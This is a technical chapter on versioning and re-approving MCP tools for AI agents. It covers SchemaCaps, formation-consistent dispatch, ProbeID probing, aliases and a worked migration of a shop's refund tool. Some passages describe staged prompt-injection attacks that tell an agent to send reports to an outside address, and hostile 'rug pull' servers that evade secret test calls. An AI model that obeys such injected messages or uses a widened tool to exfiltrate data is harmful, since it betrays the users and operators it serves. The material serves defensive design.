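Ameur and colleagues include in *K* any argument that sets a call's target, destination, identity or way of running, and exclude filters, page numbers and free text. They don't mention sums of money, which a shop would want to include. The host keeps its own list of each argument's role and never accepts one from the server. Any argument missing from that list counts as authority-bearing, so if there is no list, every argument does.

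### How SchemaCaps decides whether to ask again

SchemaCaps first determines the value of each argument in a call. If the call includes the argument, the rule uses the value given. If not, it uses the default declared in the schema, or records "server decides" if the schema declares none. Treating "server decides" as a separate value lets the rule detect changes in what a call can do when it omits an argument.

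When a server publishes a new schema for a tool that the user has approved, the host does the following:

1. It suspends the tool if the server's identity has changed, if somebody has relabelled one of its arguments as harmless, or if its annotations have become more dangerous, for example by no longer marking it read-only.
2. It keeps the approval if the input schema is identical.
3. It suspends the tool if the old schema contains rules that relate arguments to each other, because it can't then check them one at a time.
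4. It suspends the tool if a new argument appears where the old schema rejected undeclared fields, if undeclared fields become acceptable, or if an argument becomes optional, accepts `null` or gets a different default. Removing an argument that was required or had a default also counts.
5. It compares the old and new values allowed for each remaining authority-bearing argument, and suspends the tool if any new value is possible or if it can't tell.
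6. If every check passes, it attaches the approval to the new schema and logs the decision.

The host hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, reject it or tighten the policy.

The third step covers a mistake that checking each argument separately would miss. Suppose a file tool requires either `id` or `full_path`, and an update drops that requirement. Each argument could already be absent, so neither accepts anything new. But a call can now omit both, in which case the server will choose the file.

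Undeclared fields need a check because a server can widen a tool in two steps. The first release only removes `"additionalProperties": false`. The second declares a `webhook_url` field, which the schema would already have accepted, so this release doesn't appear to expand the tool. SchemaCaps therefore prompts at the first release, when the schema starts accepting undeclared fields.

A series of silent updates can't add up to more authority, since each set of permitted values lies inside the previous one. Ameur and colleagues proved this with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But the proof assumes that every comparison between schemas is correct, and no program can decide for every pair of JSON Schemas whether one permits only values that the other permits. The library they used wrongly approved 4 of 17 test comparisons. They corrected that error and added a random search for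 counterexamples.

They also generated 600 schema changes whose correct answers they could work out exactly. The version of the rule sent to the conference's reviewers let through 27 of the 330 changes that widened what an agent may do. After two fixes, it let through none of them, and none of 333 in a second set. It still flagged 46% of the changes that widened nothing, though that share depends on the artificial mix of changes.

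### What the rule found in real servers

Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and compared successive releases. They found 1,197 changes to the input schema of an existing tool, of which 580 left every old call valid. If every argument is counted as authority-bearing, 412 of those 580 changes widened at least one argument. The most common kinds of widening were adding an argument to a closed schema, allowing a wider range of values, and letting an object accept undeclared fields.

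Many of the 412 may be harmless, such as a new page-size option. To find the serious ones, the researchers first used a program that flagged arguments by name, which identified 84 changes. Two of them then labelled 176 arguments without seeing the program's answers, and a third settled their 29 disagreements. The final labels confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and added 10 the program had missed, so at least 76 compatible updates added or widened an authority-bearing argument. For example, Firecrawl, a web-scraping server, gained a `webhookUrl` argument, and a GitLab server gained a `target_project_id`.

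All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and none came from the official servers. Two of the six account for 62 of the changes. One of those two, which automates mobile phones, added two local file paths to 37 tools. The people who proposed the rule also assigned the labels. Silent widening clearly happens, but the pilot gives no useful estimate of how often a typical server does it.

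The pilot is more informative about the cost of asking. This table compares the number of re-approvals under several rules, over the same releases:

| The host asks again when | Re-approvals | What it accepts silently |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an identical definition |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | The above, and new descriptions |
| The new schema accepts any new call | 693 | 22 schema changes that SchemaCaps would question |
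| SchemaCaps finds a possible widening, counting every argument | 645 | New behaviour, new descriptions and pure narrowings |
| An old call stops working | 617 | All 412 compatible widenings |

Under every rule, the host would also ask about the 907 tools that servers added. SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule produce nearly the same number of questions about existing tools, but often about different changes. A host that checks compatibility asks when an argument becomes required, which gives the agent no new power, but accepts Desktop Commander's `shell` without asking.

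*Pinning*, which ties an approval to an exact version or hash, still catches some changes that SchemaCaps misses. A hostile server can change what a tool does and disguise the change with a slightly narrower schema or a reworded description. A host that pins the whole definition would prompt for approval in either case, while a SchemaCaps host would accept both, so a team that doesn't trust its servers should pin the whole definition. Even without an attacker, a reworded description can lead the agent to act differently. But about 40% of the prompts under full pinning concerned only a description or title, so a team that trusts its servers might accept that risk to avoid them.

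Ameur and colleagues also staged attacks in which an injected message asked for reports to be sent to an outside address. SchemaCaps blocked every attack that needed a wider schema. The agent in these tests was a script that always obeyed the message. A script is enough to test the host's decision, which depends only on schemas and calls, but it can't measure how often a real model would use a new argument to cause harm.

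### What hosts do now

Other software has long had checks on what an update can change. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites package managers, which pin a dependency's hash, and phones, which ask for consent again when an update changes an app's declared capabilities. Under MCP, it argues, users in effect consent to a tool's name, and the server can change everything else.

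Ameur and colleagues checked eight products in September 2026. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again when an approved tool's schema widens. The official TypeScript and Python development kits pass the new definition along. VS Code's source code ties approvals to an identifier built from the tool's name, and Claude Code's documentation describes rules that match tools by name. The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only a tool's description, not its schema. The researchers couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do, because the documentation for those products doesn't cover the case. They ran only four of the eight products and relied on code or documentation for the rest.

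The remaining product, Vercel's AI SDK, does not flag changes by default but can be set up to flag any change. Vercel's *ai@7.0.19* describes two functions that record a tool's description, schema and title when a developer decides to trust the tool, then compare later versions with that record. The application has to store the record and decide how to respond. FastMCP's *tool fingerprinting* likewise gives a recipe for hashing definitions and leaves developers to choose what to include.

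Re-approval after an update also depends on the system having asked for approval in the first place. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 16 development kits and found that none requires approval by default, although 12 offer a way to add it. It also cites a study in which only 37.2% of MCP client applications had an approval step that blocks the call.

ChatGPT, which the survey didn't cover, does pin tool definitions. It keeps a "frozen" snapshot of an approved app's tools until an administrator republishes it, according to a reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in the OpenAI developer forum thread *MCP App updates / notification*. But the snapshot fixes only the definitions. According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, calls still go to the developer's live server. The developer can therefore replace the handler while the model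 still reads the approved definition.

### The same call under two versions

GitHub's MCP server has a `create_repository` tool with an optional `private` argument. In version 1.3, a call that omitted the argument created a public repository. Version 1.4, from June 2026, creates a private one, and GitHub's documentation for that version lists the new default. The update broke no calls and made the tool safer.

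The danger comes from rolling back the update. Suppose an agent reads the version 1.4 definition and prepares the call `{"name": "project-x"}`, leaving out `private` because its default is what the user wants. While the call waits for approval, the operator finds an unrelated bug and restores version 1.3. The user approves, the host sends the call, and the old handler makes the repository public.

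In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) reproduced this with the published versions and a local program in place of GitHub's service. They kept calls waiting while a standard deployment system replaced version 1.4 with 1.3 behind an unchanged network address. Every waiting call then requested a public repository. This doesn't require an attacker. The same thing happened when old and new copies ran side by side and a load balancer chose between them at random.

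They also tested a complete commercial agent, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, on a made-up tool whose default recipient changed while each call was waiting for permission. All 12 calls went to the new recipient.

SchemaCaps wouldn't help much here because it compares defaults declared in the schema. It treats a default that exists only in a description or in the handler's code as "server decides" both before and after the change.

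Kim and Kang found similar reversals in other published software:

- Microsoft's Azure server has an option for public network access. When a call omits it, one test release turns access off, and the release before turns it on.
- DBHub, a database server, has a read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refuses a call that changes the database, while version 0.22.2 carries it out.
- The reference server for Git, a version-control program, once treated a crafted argument as a command option and wrote a file. A patched version rejects the same argument.

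In the DBHub and Git cases, the relevant definition was identical in both versions, so even pinning the full definition would not have detected the change. All of these cases are laboratory reproductions, and Kim and Kang don't report a case in which a company lost data this way.

The simplest remedy for the GitHub and Azure cases is to require a value wherever a default decides who sees something, as recommended earlier for `refund_order`. A call with `private: true` created a private repository under both GitHub versions. Requiring a value wouldn't have protected DBHub's users, because the call already stated its query in full and the change was in the handler's checks.

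An approval can also remain in force after a change to a script, a file path, a configuration entry or a policy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reviewed 17 published security flaws, since fixed, in which a product did something lasting that its approval or policy didn't cover, and five of them involved this problem. It also notes that two common agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, don't reread the approval policy or check outside conditions when an approved call runs.

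### Tying a pending call to its version

Kim and Kang's solution, *formation-consistent dispatch*, ties each call to the version of the tool that the model had in view when it wrote the call. It works as follows:

1. When the model forms a call, the host stores the arguments, the tool definition and the identity of the exact handler and configuration behind it.
2. The host may also record one successor version, provided there is evidence that this particular call would have an acceptable effect there.
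3. When the call is ready to run, a gateway sends it to the original version if that version still accepts calls.
4. If the operator has fully retired the original, with no calls still in progress, the gateway may use the recorded successor.
5. A last check, just before the action takes effect, confirms that the right version is running.
6. If neither version is available, the gateway refuses the call, and the model has to form a new one for approval.

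Later events can remove a version from a pending call's record but can never add one. A successor version certified as safe after the call was approved applies only to new calls, because the original approval didn't cover it.

The evidence in the second step comes from the handler's source code. For each tool, a person writes and reviews a profile that describes where to look in the code and which effects matter. A program then uses the profile to predict what one specific call would do. For GitHub, it finds the line that reads `private` and the value used when the argument is missing. The successor qualifies if

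*actual effects* ⊆ *predicted effects* ⊆ *approved effects*

The program checks the second inclusion. The first depends on the profile being right, which the system has to assume.

To compare this method with simpler policies, Kim and Kang created and approved two calls under GitHub's version 1.4, one with `private: true` and one without the argument. They repeated each three times, retired version 1.4 and made version 1.3 available.

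| Policy for the six pending calls | With `private: true`, completed | Without it, completed | Public repositories | New approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to version 1.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Refuse everything on version 1.3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow everything on version 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |

This is closer to a worked example than a measurement because it has only two distinct calls. Pinning was just as safe as the new method, but it required a second approval for three harmless calls.

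That advantage requires extra work and slows the system down. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 releases. The profiles worked unchanged on 29, but the other three needed a human reviewer because DBHub's developers had moved the relevant code. In a test across several machines, the checks added about 10 milliseconds to each call, and with 32 simultaneous requests the system handled 63% as much traffic as it did without them. The operator must also know exactly which version is running, and usually can't find that out when someone else hosts the server.

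Pinning is probably enough for the shop's refunds, because few calls will be waiting when an update arrives and the agent can easily form them again. Formation-consistent dispatch makes more sense for a company with thousands of long-running tasks, where every release would otherwise cancel approved work.

### Tools that turn hostile

Everything described so far could happen with an honest developer. In a *rug pull*, a server behaves well until people have approved it and then changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to do this. The server can replace a tool's description, redirect its calls to another machine, add a back door behind the same interface, pull in a malicious dependency, or change so gradually that no single step attracts attention. Pinning the tool's definition stops the first of these, but the others can leave the definition unchanged.

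*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to catch such changes by testing what the tool does. When a team admits a tool, the system sends it up to 512 test calls and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those calls, ignores fields that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the new answers differ too much from the stored ones. The selection must be secret because a hostile server that recognizes the test calls can answer them correctly and behave differently on the rest.

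If a change affects a share φ of possible inputs, then *m* random test calls have this chance of reaching it:

1 − (1 − φ)^*m*

If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 calls have about an 81% chance of including an affected input. The system may still miss the change, because it tolerates small differences in case they are noise. In one test with all the stored calls, a change of this size went undetected on 14 of 22 tools. Stricter thresholds did better, but the researchers added them after seeing these results.

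Another experiment put ProbeID in front of an agent working on 16 tasks with tools from four servers, some of which had been replaced with versions that returned wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored test calls did not trigger the altered behaviour, so repeating those calls would not have found it. The agent's measured task success was 100% with and without the wrong values, so a team that monitored only task completion would not have noticed them.

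Over eleven weeks, Chen and colleagues also retested 59 tools on 16 real servers without changing the pinned versions. Seven gave different answers. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and one was a recommender for Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed after a reinstall because they allowed a range of versions for a library they depended on. None of these changes suggests malice, but they show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its package version is pinned.

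Test calls work well for tools that only read data. The shop can safely repeat `view_order` on a sample order, but it can't keep issuing real refunds to check that `refund_order` still works as before, and the payment provider's test mode may not run the same code. ProbeID also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying the data elsewhere. The shop has to guard against that with the sandbox and the credential it gives the server.

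### Would more questions only teach people to click "approve"?

Ameur and colleagues concede that 645 questions in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping". Nobody seems to have studied how people answer questions about updated tools. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which testers refused less often the more prompts they had answered. ChatGPT users can also choose to be asked to approve only important changes made through connected apps, according to OpenAI (2026), so people who find the questions tiresome may switch many of them off.

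The objection is strongest against pinning everything. For the third-party servers in the pilot, a full pin would have produced about eight questions per update, and SchemaCaps fewer than three. For the official servers, SchemaCaps would have produced about one question for every eight updates. Hosts could ask fewer questions by grouping related changes. For example, when the phone-automation server added the same two file paths to 37 tools, the user needed to make only one decision.

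Like any approval prompt, the question should describe the effect of the change, such as "`execute_command` now lets the agent choose which program interprets its commands". SchemaCaps can supply this detail because it identifies which argument widened.

It also helps to put the questions to someone whose job is to know the answers. With ChatGPT's snapshots, an administrator reviews an app once for the whole organization. According to the forum reply about snapshots, however, administrators get no notice that an app needs review, and users may run into errors until somebody publishes the update. At the shop, the developer who maintains the agent should answer these questions, rather than the support staff who use it.

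The host often doesn't need to ask the user about a compatible widening. Every old call still works, so the host can keep showing the model the old definition and reject any call that goes beyond it. The handler may still have changed, but the agent gets no new arguments. Desktop Commander's users could have installed version 0.1.35 this way and considered the `shell` argument only when one of them wanted it.

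## How can a tool be revised after deployment without breaking what depends on it?

A host can keep showing the model an old definition only while the server still accepts the calls that definition describes. Eventually the shop will need a change that breaks old calls. It then has to move the agent's prompt, saved scripts and permission rules to a new tool while customers are still asking for refunds. MCP helps hosts detect changes to a tool list, but the people who run the servers and hosts have to do most of the remaining work.

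### What MCP can and can't version

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) explains that every MCP request carries a version date, so the server can accept or reject each request separately. Earlier revisions settled the version in a handshake. The date covers only the protocol, so two servers can use the same revision of MCP and have completely different tools called `refund_order`.

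A tool definition has no standard field for a version number or a deprecation mark. A common workaround is to put the version in the tool's name, as in `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, one of the specification's sample names. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) reports that the public MCP registry requires a version number, but only for the server as a whole. A server that goes from 1.4 to 2.0 may have changed one tool out of forty, and the version number doesn't identify which.

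Hosts can learn about a change in two ways. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the faster one, in which a host opens a long-lived stream and subscribes to notices that the tool list has changed. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the host has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. Servers don't have to offer these notices, and GitLab's server doesn't.

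The slower way is an expiry time. Every tool list now comes with a `ttlMs` value, the number of milliseconds for which a host may treat the list as fresh. The specification's example uses 300,000, or five minutes. Under Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the host checks the list's age when it next needs the list and fetches a new one if the old one has expired. The value is only an estimate, so a server may change its tools sooner. A host that can't reach the server may keep using an expired list. A host may also fetch the list early if a call fails because the tool is unknown or the arguments are invalid. That helps when a tool is renamed, but not when a default changes, because the old calls still succeed.

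The 2026-07-28 revision also stopped allowing servers to vary their tool lists between connections, so a server can't phase in an upgrade by keeping the old tools for hosts that connected earlier.

### Two proposals and a deprecation policy

Two proposals would let hosts track individual tools. SEP-1575 (Specification Enhancement Proposal) would let a host state which version of each tool it requires. GitLab's *MCP server development guidelines* describe a working feature that uses this proposed format. SEP-1766 would make servers publish a SHA-256 digest of each tool (a short fingerprint that changes when its input changes), so that a host could pin the tool and detect later changes. If the digest covers only the tool's definition, it would miss changes to the handler behind that definition, such as DBHub's.

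MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that already implements digests, listed SEP-1766 as an open proposal on 1 May 2026. Neither proposal appears in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026, so neither is part of the protocol. The index doesn't show whether anyone is still working on them.

MCP has a formal deprecation policy, SEP-2596, but it doesn't apply to tools. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, or ninety days if the feature presents an active security risk. The policy covers features of the core specification, such as its messages and transports, so the shop could delete `refund_order` tomorrow without breaching it.

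The policy is still a useful model for a team that publishes tools. Whoever deprecates a feature must document how to migrate, and any replacement must already be in force. A single public page lists everything due for removal, with the earliest date for each. Official development kits should also warn when a program uses a deprecated feature. The policy was partly a response to complaints from large implementers that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". An old refund handler is also risky to keep because it can still pay out money.

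### Ways to change a tool

Without a standard version field, developers have settled on several methods:

| Method | What keeps working | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Optional addition to the existing tool | Every old call | The definition grows, and the new argument may widen authority |
| New name for a new meaning | The old tool, while the server still offers it | The two tools are easy to confuse, and every prompt and rule has to move |
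| Old name kept as an alias | Calls or settings that use the old name | An alias can't supply missing arguments, and it is hard to remove later |
| Date in the tool's type | Callers that chose an earlier date | The provider has to run several versions |
| Numbered versions side by side | Callers that request a version | Other callers may get the new version without notice |
| Approved snapshot of the definition | The definition that somebody reviewed | Somebody has to review every update, and the handler can still change |

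Under GitLab's guidelines, developers revise a tool mainly by adding to it. They may add an optional argument or a result field, but must treat a changed default or a changed meaning as a breaking change. If an argument may one day need several values, GitLab declares it as a list from the start and limits the list to one entry. Raising that limit later leaves old calls valid, while replacing a single value with a list would break them.

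That advice is better suited to tools that read data than to tools that spend money. Suppose the shop's refund tool took a list of items, and a permission rule checked only the amount of the first entry. If the shop raised the list's limit to five entries, the rule would not check the other four amounts. GitLab avoids this problem in its permission checks by looking up every entry in a list.

The guidelines also forbid stating default values anywhere in a tool definition. GPT-based hosts copy a stated default into every call, which can add filters that the user didn't request or overwrite fields during an update. If a developer later changes the default, many callers will still be sending the old value.

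### Aliases at GitHub and GitLab

GitHub's MCP server keeps aliases for renamed tools. Users can list the tools they want the server to load, and GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* describes how the server silently replaces old names with new ones. A user who lists `get_issue`, for example, gets `issue_read`. The guide lists 25 old names, which map to only six tools because GitHub had merged many narrow ones. GitHub (2026) announced one of these mergers, which left three tools for its project boards, one each for listing, getting and writing.

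An alias works well for a pure rename, but after a merger it can give an agent more authority than the user chose. For example, `add_project_item`, `update_project_item` and `delete_project_item` are all aliases for `projects_write`. A user who had enabled only `add_project_item`, perhaps so that the agent couldn't delete anything, now gets a tool that can delete. Similarly, `run_workflow` is an alias for a tool that can also delete the logs of earlier runs. The user's access token may still block these actions, but the alias has removed a limit without the user's consent.

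GitHub has also advised users of its agent workflows to enable whole groups of tools, because the names of individual tools may change between versions. Settings then keep working when a tool is renamed, but permission for a group also covers any tool GitHub later adds to it.

When GitLab shortened the name of its `gitlab_search` tool to `search`, it kept the old name as an alias, so the server lists only `search` but still accepts calls to `gitlab_search`. The server adds the prefix `gitlab_` to its tools, which had made the full name `gitlab_gitlab_search`. The developer who renamed the tool considered listing both names for a while, with the old one marked as deprecated, but GitLab's *Draft: Rename gitlab_search mcp tool to search* explains that nobody could be sure connected hosts would fetch the list again before the old name disappeared.

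tianpan.co's *MCP Tool Deprecation* (2026), an opinion piece, recommends listing both names until at least one new generation of models and one round of host updates have passed. It argues that a rename changes what the model reads, and that keeping the old name alive takes only a line of code. These two approaches solve different problems. An unlisted alias helps a host with an outdated list, and it avoids showing the model two tools that do the same thing. But a host with the current list may reject the old name before the call reaches the server, so an unlisted alias may not help a model that writes the old name out of habit.

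An alias has to work everywhere the old name is stored, and GitLab initially missed one of those places. People who build agents on GitLab choose a set of tools, and GitLab saves the names. When an agent started, GitLab kept only the saved names that were also on the current tool list. Aliases weren't on that list, so an agent saved with `gitlab_search` lost its search tool. According to GitLab's bug report *MCP server*, the agent kept running without the tool and nobody got an error. A second renamed tool had the same problem.

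The fix translates saved names into current ones before comparing them with the list. To test it, the developer gave an agent the search tool, renamed the tool and asked the agent to search. According to GitLab's *Map stored agent tool aliases to canonical names*, the old code silently blocked the search and the new code ran it. A test that only called the tool by its old name would have passed even before the fix.

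GitLab can't yet remove any of its aliases because it uses them to match some of the administrators' rules to tools. These rules allow a tool, deny it or require approval, and deleting an alias could silently disable a rule that denies access. Aliases also can't help when the arguments change. If GitLab moves one action out of a merged tool into a separate tool, callers have to stop sending the `action` argument, so somebody has to update each caller.

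### Letting the caller choose a version

GitLab has also tried numbered versions. Its *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* describes a plan to support the current version of each tool and the one before it. Under GitLab's current guidelines, developers should not change an existing tool by registering a new version. Most hosts don't request a specific version and so get the newest one, which means the change would affect them as soon as GitLab deployed it.

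A host can request an exact version by adding, for example, `"get_pipeline": "0.1.0"` to the call's metadata. GitLab rejects ranges like "0.1.0 or any later compatible version", because the server would then pick the version and could change it without notice. The request affects only the call, so the host should also keep showing the model that version's definition. Otherwise the model may write calls for the new definition, and the host will send them to the old handler.

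Dated types avoid GitLab's main problem because they have no default version. Anthropic's API uses types such as `bash_20250124` for the company's own ready-made tools. Developers have to include a date to use a tool, so a newer version doesn't affect existing programs. This approach suits a provider with a few widely used tools and the staff to maintain several versions of each. The shop, by contrast, has one agent and can usually update it together with the tool.

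Catalogs and app directories pin versions for users. ChatGPT keeps its snapshot of an approved app's tools, and Docker (2025) introduced commit pinning for its MCP catalog, which ties an entry to an exact state of the server's source code. Pinning the code catches handler changes that a snapshot of the definitions would miss, though it can't pin a remote service that the code calls. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* describes a registry that marks each server version as draft, active, deprecated or deleted. This provides the deprecation mark that MCP's tool definitions lack, but it again applies to a whole server, not to individual tools.

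### When the tools change during a conversation

Changing the tool list mid-conversation costs money, because the host loses the provider's discount on reused text for everything after the change. Suppose a conversation has reached 20,000 tokens and reused text costs a tenth of the normal price. Reusing all of it costs as much as 2,000 new tokens, but if a definition near the start has changed, the host pays full price for nearly all 20,000. The same thing happens if a server returns unchanged tools in a different order, which is why the Model Context Protocol now recommends a fixed order.

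The conversation may also contain calls to tools that no longer exist. If the agent refunded a lamp with `refund_order` ten messages ago, the model still has a successful example of that call in its context and may copy it.

The simplest solution is to keep the tool list unchanged during a conversation and give new tools only to new conversations. A support conversation lasts minutes or hours, so the shop loses little by waiting. An agent that works for weeks needs a planned switch to the new tools, ideally between tasks. The host can then add a message that names the retired tool and its replacement, and summarize the earlier messages so the old calls no longer appear.

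*RFC 001* (2026), from the small vendor MCProspero, sorts changes by how urgently a running agent needs them. The model adopts minor changes silently, mentions new tools or arguments at a natural pause, and stops to ask the user to reconnect if old calls would break. This depends on the model following instructions, so the server should still reject any call it can't carry out correctly.

### Removing, hiding or refusing a tool

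A server can withdraw a tool by deleting it, leaving it off the list, or keeping it and refusing calls. A call to a deleted tool gets an "unknown tool" error, which gives the model no hint about what to do next.

Hiding a tool from the list doesn't disable it. GitLab lets developers mark a tool as unlisted, which removes it from the list but leaves it callable. GitLab also checks whether a tool is available to a particular user, but this too affects only the list, so a host that already has the tool's name can still call it. GitHub's server hides tools that the user's classic access token has no permission for, which is safer because the token itself doesn't permit the action.

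A server that refuses a call to a retired tool can name the replacement in an ordinary tool error. For `refund_order`, the message might read, "This tool is no longer available. No refund was issued. Call `view_order` for the item number, then use `refund_item`." The shop can remove `refund_order` from the tool list in new conversations and keep its handler running to answer any remaining calls with that message.

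### Moving `refund_order` to new tools

`refund_order` can refund part of an order, but it records only an amount. Suppose the shop wants to tie every partial refund to a particular item, so it can tell whether the lamp or the bulbs cost it money. It also wants to offer store credit as a second destination for refunds.

The first step is to *classify each change*:

| Change | Do all old calls stay valid? | Does it widen authority? | Decision |
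|---|---|---|---|
| `view_order` also returns item numbers | Yes | No | Add the field to the existing tool |
| A refund must name an item | No | No | Create `refund_item` |
| A refund may go to store credit | Yes, if the argument is optional | Yes | Create `issue_store_credit` |

The shop could keep `refund_order` and make the item optional, but agents would then leave it out and the records would stay incomplete. It could also add an optional `destination` argument, but every existing approval for card refunds would then cover store credit too, which nobody has decided to allow. If store credit has a separate tool, a permission system that blocks unlisted calls will block it until somebody writes a rule for it.

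An alias from `refund_order` to `refund_item` wouldn't work, because an old call doesn't contain an item number. The server could fill in the item when an order contains only one, but guessing for other orders would produce the kind of bad records the shop is trying to fix.

Next, the developer *adds the new tools* and leaves the old one running. Before that, `view_order` has to return item numbers, because the model can't call `refund_item` without them. All three handlers that give money or credit must share one running total for each customer. If each had its own $150 limit, the most the agent could give one customer would rise from $150 to $450 during the changeover.

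The shop then *tests the new tools with agents on recorded tasks*. It runs past requests, with copies of the orders they concern, against the payment provider's test mode. The customers' later messages are less useful because they were replies to the old agent, so another model or a staff member has to play the customer. One group of runs uses the old tools and prompt, and the other uses the new tools and prompt.

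Recorded tasks favour the old tools, because nobody asked for store credit when the agent couldn't give it. The shop should add tasks such as these:

- A customer writes "I want my money back", and store credit would be the wrong answer.
- A customer received $10 for the lamp through `refund_order` last week and now asks for the rest.
- A customer asks for both a refund and credit for the same lamp.
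- The lamp belongs to somebody else's order.

A small number of runs is likely to miss a rare mistake. If the agent confuses money with credit in 1% of conversations, 50 runs have about a 39% chance of including at least one such case, while 300 runs have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

If the tests go well, the shop *releases the tools to a few conversations*. Its host can choose the tool list at the start of each conversation. If the tools come from a separate server, the host can use a different credential for the trial group, since MCP allows the list to depend on the caller's authorization. Each conversation should get either the old refund tool or the new ones. Showing all three would make the model choose between `refund_order` and `refund_item`, and similar tools caused most of the errors in the drift experiments. With 400 refund conversations a day, a 10% trial takes about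 a week to reach 300 conversations.

The trial group also needs the new prompt and permission rules from the start. During the trial, a person should approve every use of `issue_store_credit`, because the shop has no record yet of how the agent uses it.

Once the trial has succeeded, every new conversation gets the new tools, and the shop *lets pending calls finish*. Under the 2026-07-28 revision, the server keeps no session that would record which list a conversation started with, so the old handler has to accept calls until the last one could arrive:

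*overlap* = *list expiry* + *longest conversation* + *longest wait for approval*

With a five-minute expiry, a two-hour limit on conversations and a 24-hour limit on approvals, the old handler has to run for just over 26 hours. The host must enforce these limits for this figure to hold. If an old request is still waiting after that, the agent can create a new one with `refund_item` and ask for approval again.

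Saved scripts and other agents may keep calling `refund_order` for months, so the shop has to update everything that still depends on the old name. A text search for `refund_order` will find most of the prompts, scripts, tests and rules that use it, and the shop needs to search saved memories too. The handler should also log who calls it, because some callers may be outside the shop's files. The script that refunds a damaged delivery needs a new call and a new loop, because it now has to find the lamp in each order.

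Someone should rewrite the permission rules by hand. A rule that allowed up to $18.50 on order A-20417 becomes a rule for `refund_item` that also specifies the lamp. Also copying the old rule to `issue_store_credit` would let the agent compensate the customer twice, unless the check on the shared total prevented it.

Finally, the shop *withdraws the old tool*. New conversations no longer list it, so the handler can start returning the message that names `refund_item`. When the log has shown no calls for a month, the shop deletes the old rules and then the handler. According to GitLab's guidelines, if the tool is removed first, its rules can stay in GitLab's database, where administrators can neither edit nor delete them. Deleting the rules while the handler still pays refunds would be worse, because one of them might forbid a call.

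The shop should never reuse the name `refund_order` for another tool. If it does, a forgotten script that still calls that name may do something nobody intended, instead of failing in a way that is easy to notice.

### Going back to the old tools

Until the shop closes the old handler, it can roll back by giving new conversations the old tool list, prompt and rules. Conversations that already have the new tools should normally keep them to the end. Because the new tools have their own names, a pending call to `refund_item` can't reach the old handler. GitHub's `create_repository` kept the same name when it changed, so after a rollback, a pending call could reach the old handler and make a repository public.

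The old tools also have to read the new tools' records correctly. If `refund_item` records a refund only against the lamp, the old handler may check the order's refund total, find no refund and pay again. Each new refund should therefore also update the order's `refunded_cents`. The shop should test this before the trial by making a refund with the new tool and then requesting another with the old one.

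Customers keep any store credit they received before a rollback, so staff need a way to view and honour it even while the agent can't issue more.

GitLab released its alias repair behind a feature flag, a switch that changes a program's behaviour without a new release. The team had identified beforehand that the main risk was a wrong translation giving an agent the wrong tool. Switching the flag off would bring back the old bug, which silently removed tools from agents. The team evidently preferred a familiar failure to an unknown one, which is usually the right choice when only a few users are affected.

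### Removing a power at once

Now suppose somebody discovers that `issue_store_credit` accepts orders belonging to other customers, and attackers have started to exploit it. The careful order above would leave the tool running for more than a day. The shop should do this instead:

1. Block the action where it takes effect, by switching off the handler or revoking the credential it uses.
2. Cancel calls that are waiting for approval, and suspend standing approvals for the tool.
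3. Return an error that tells the model the tool is closed and that it should pass the request to staff.
4. Remove the tool from the list and send a notice of the change.
5. Use the logs to find credit that the tool has already issued, and freeze it if necessary.

Revoking the credential should come before changing the tool list, because revocation works whatever list the host has. Changing the list may not stop calls, since a host may use the old list until it expires, the notice reaches only hosts that subscribed to it, and a hidden tool may still accept calls. Steps 3 and 4 mainly keep agents from wasting time on a tool that no longer works.

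A gateway in front of the server can help if nobody can change the handler quickly. Requests over HTTP now carry the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header, so the gateway can reject all calls to `issue_store_credit` without reading their contents. It also has to block every alias, and it can't stop a script that reaches the same function by another route.

If `issue_store_credit` and `refund_item` share a credential, revoking it also stops ordinary refunds. The shop can avoid this by giving each handler its own database account or key in advance. It should also test the switch once on a quiet day, including with a batch of refunds half finished, because the logs must then show which customers have already received their money.

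### Did narrow tools make the migration easier?

Narrow tools mostly made the change easier for the shop. The developer could state the effect of each new tool in a sentence, and the trial involved only conversations about refunds. Permission for card refunds didn't extend to store credit, and the shop could switch store credit off without changing anything else. The refunds team could also make all of these decisions itself.

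If the agent had used `run_sql` with an account that could write to every table, it could have issued store credit as soon as a developer created a table for store credit, before anybody had run a test or written a rule. Finding the saved queries that needed updating would also have been harder, because a search for the tool's name would have returned every query in the shop, not just those about refunds.

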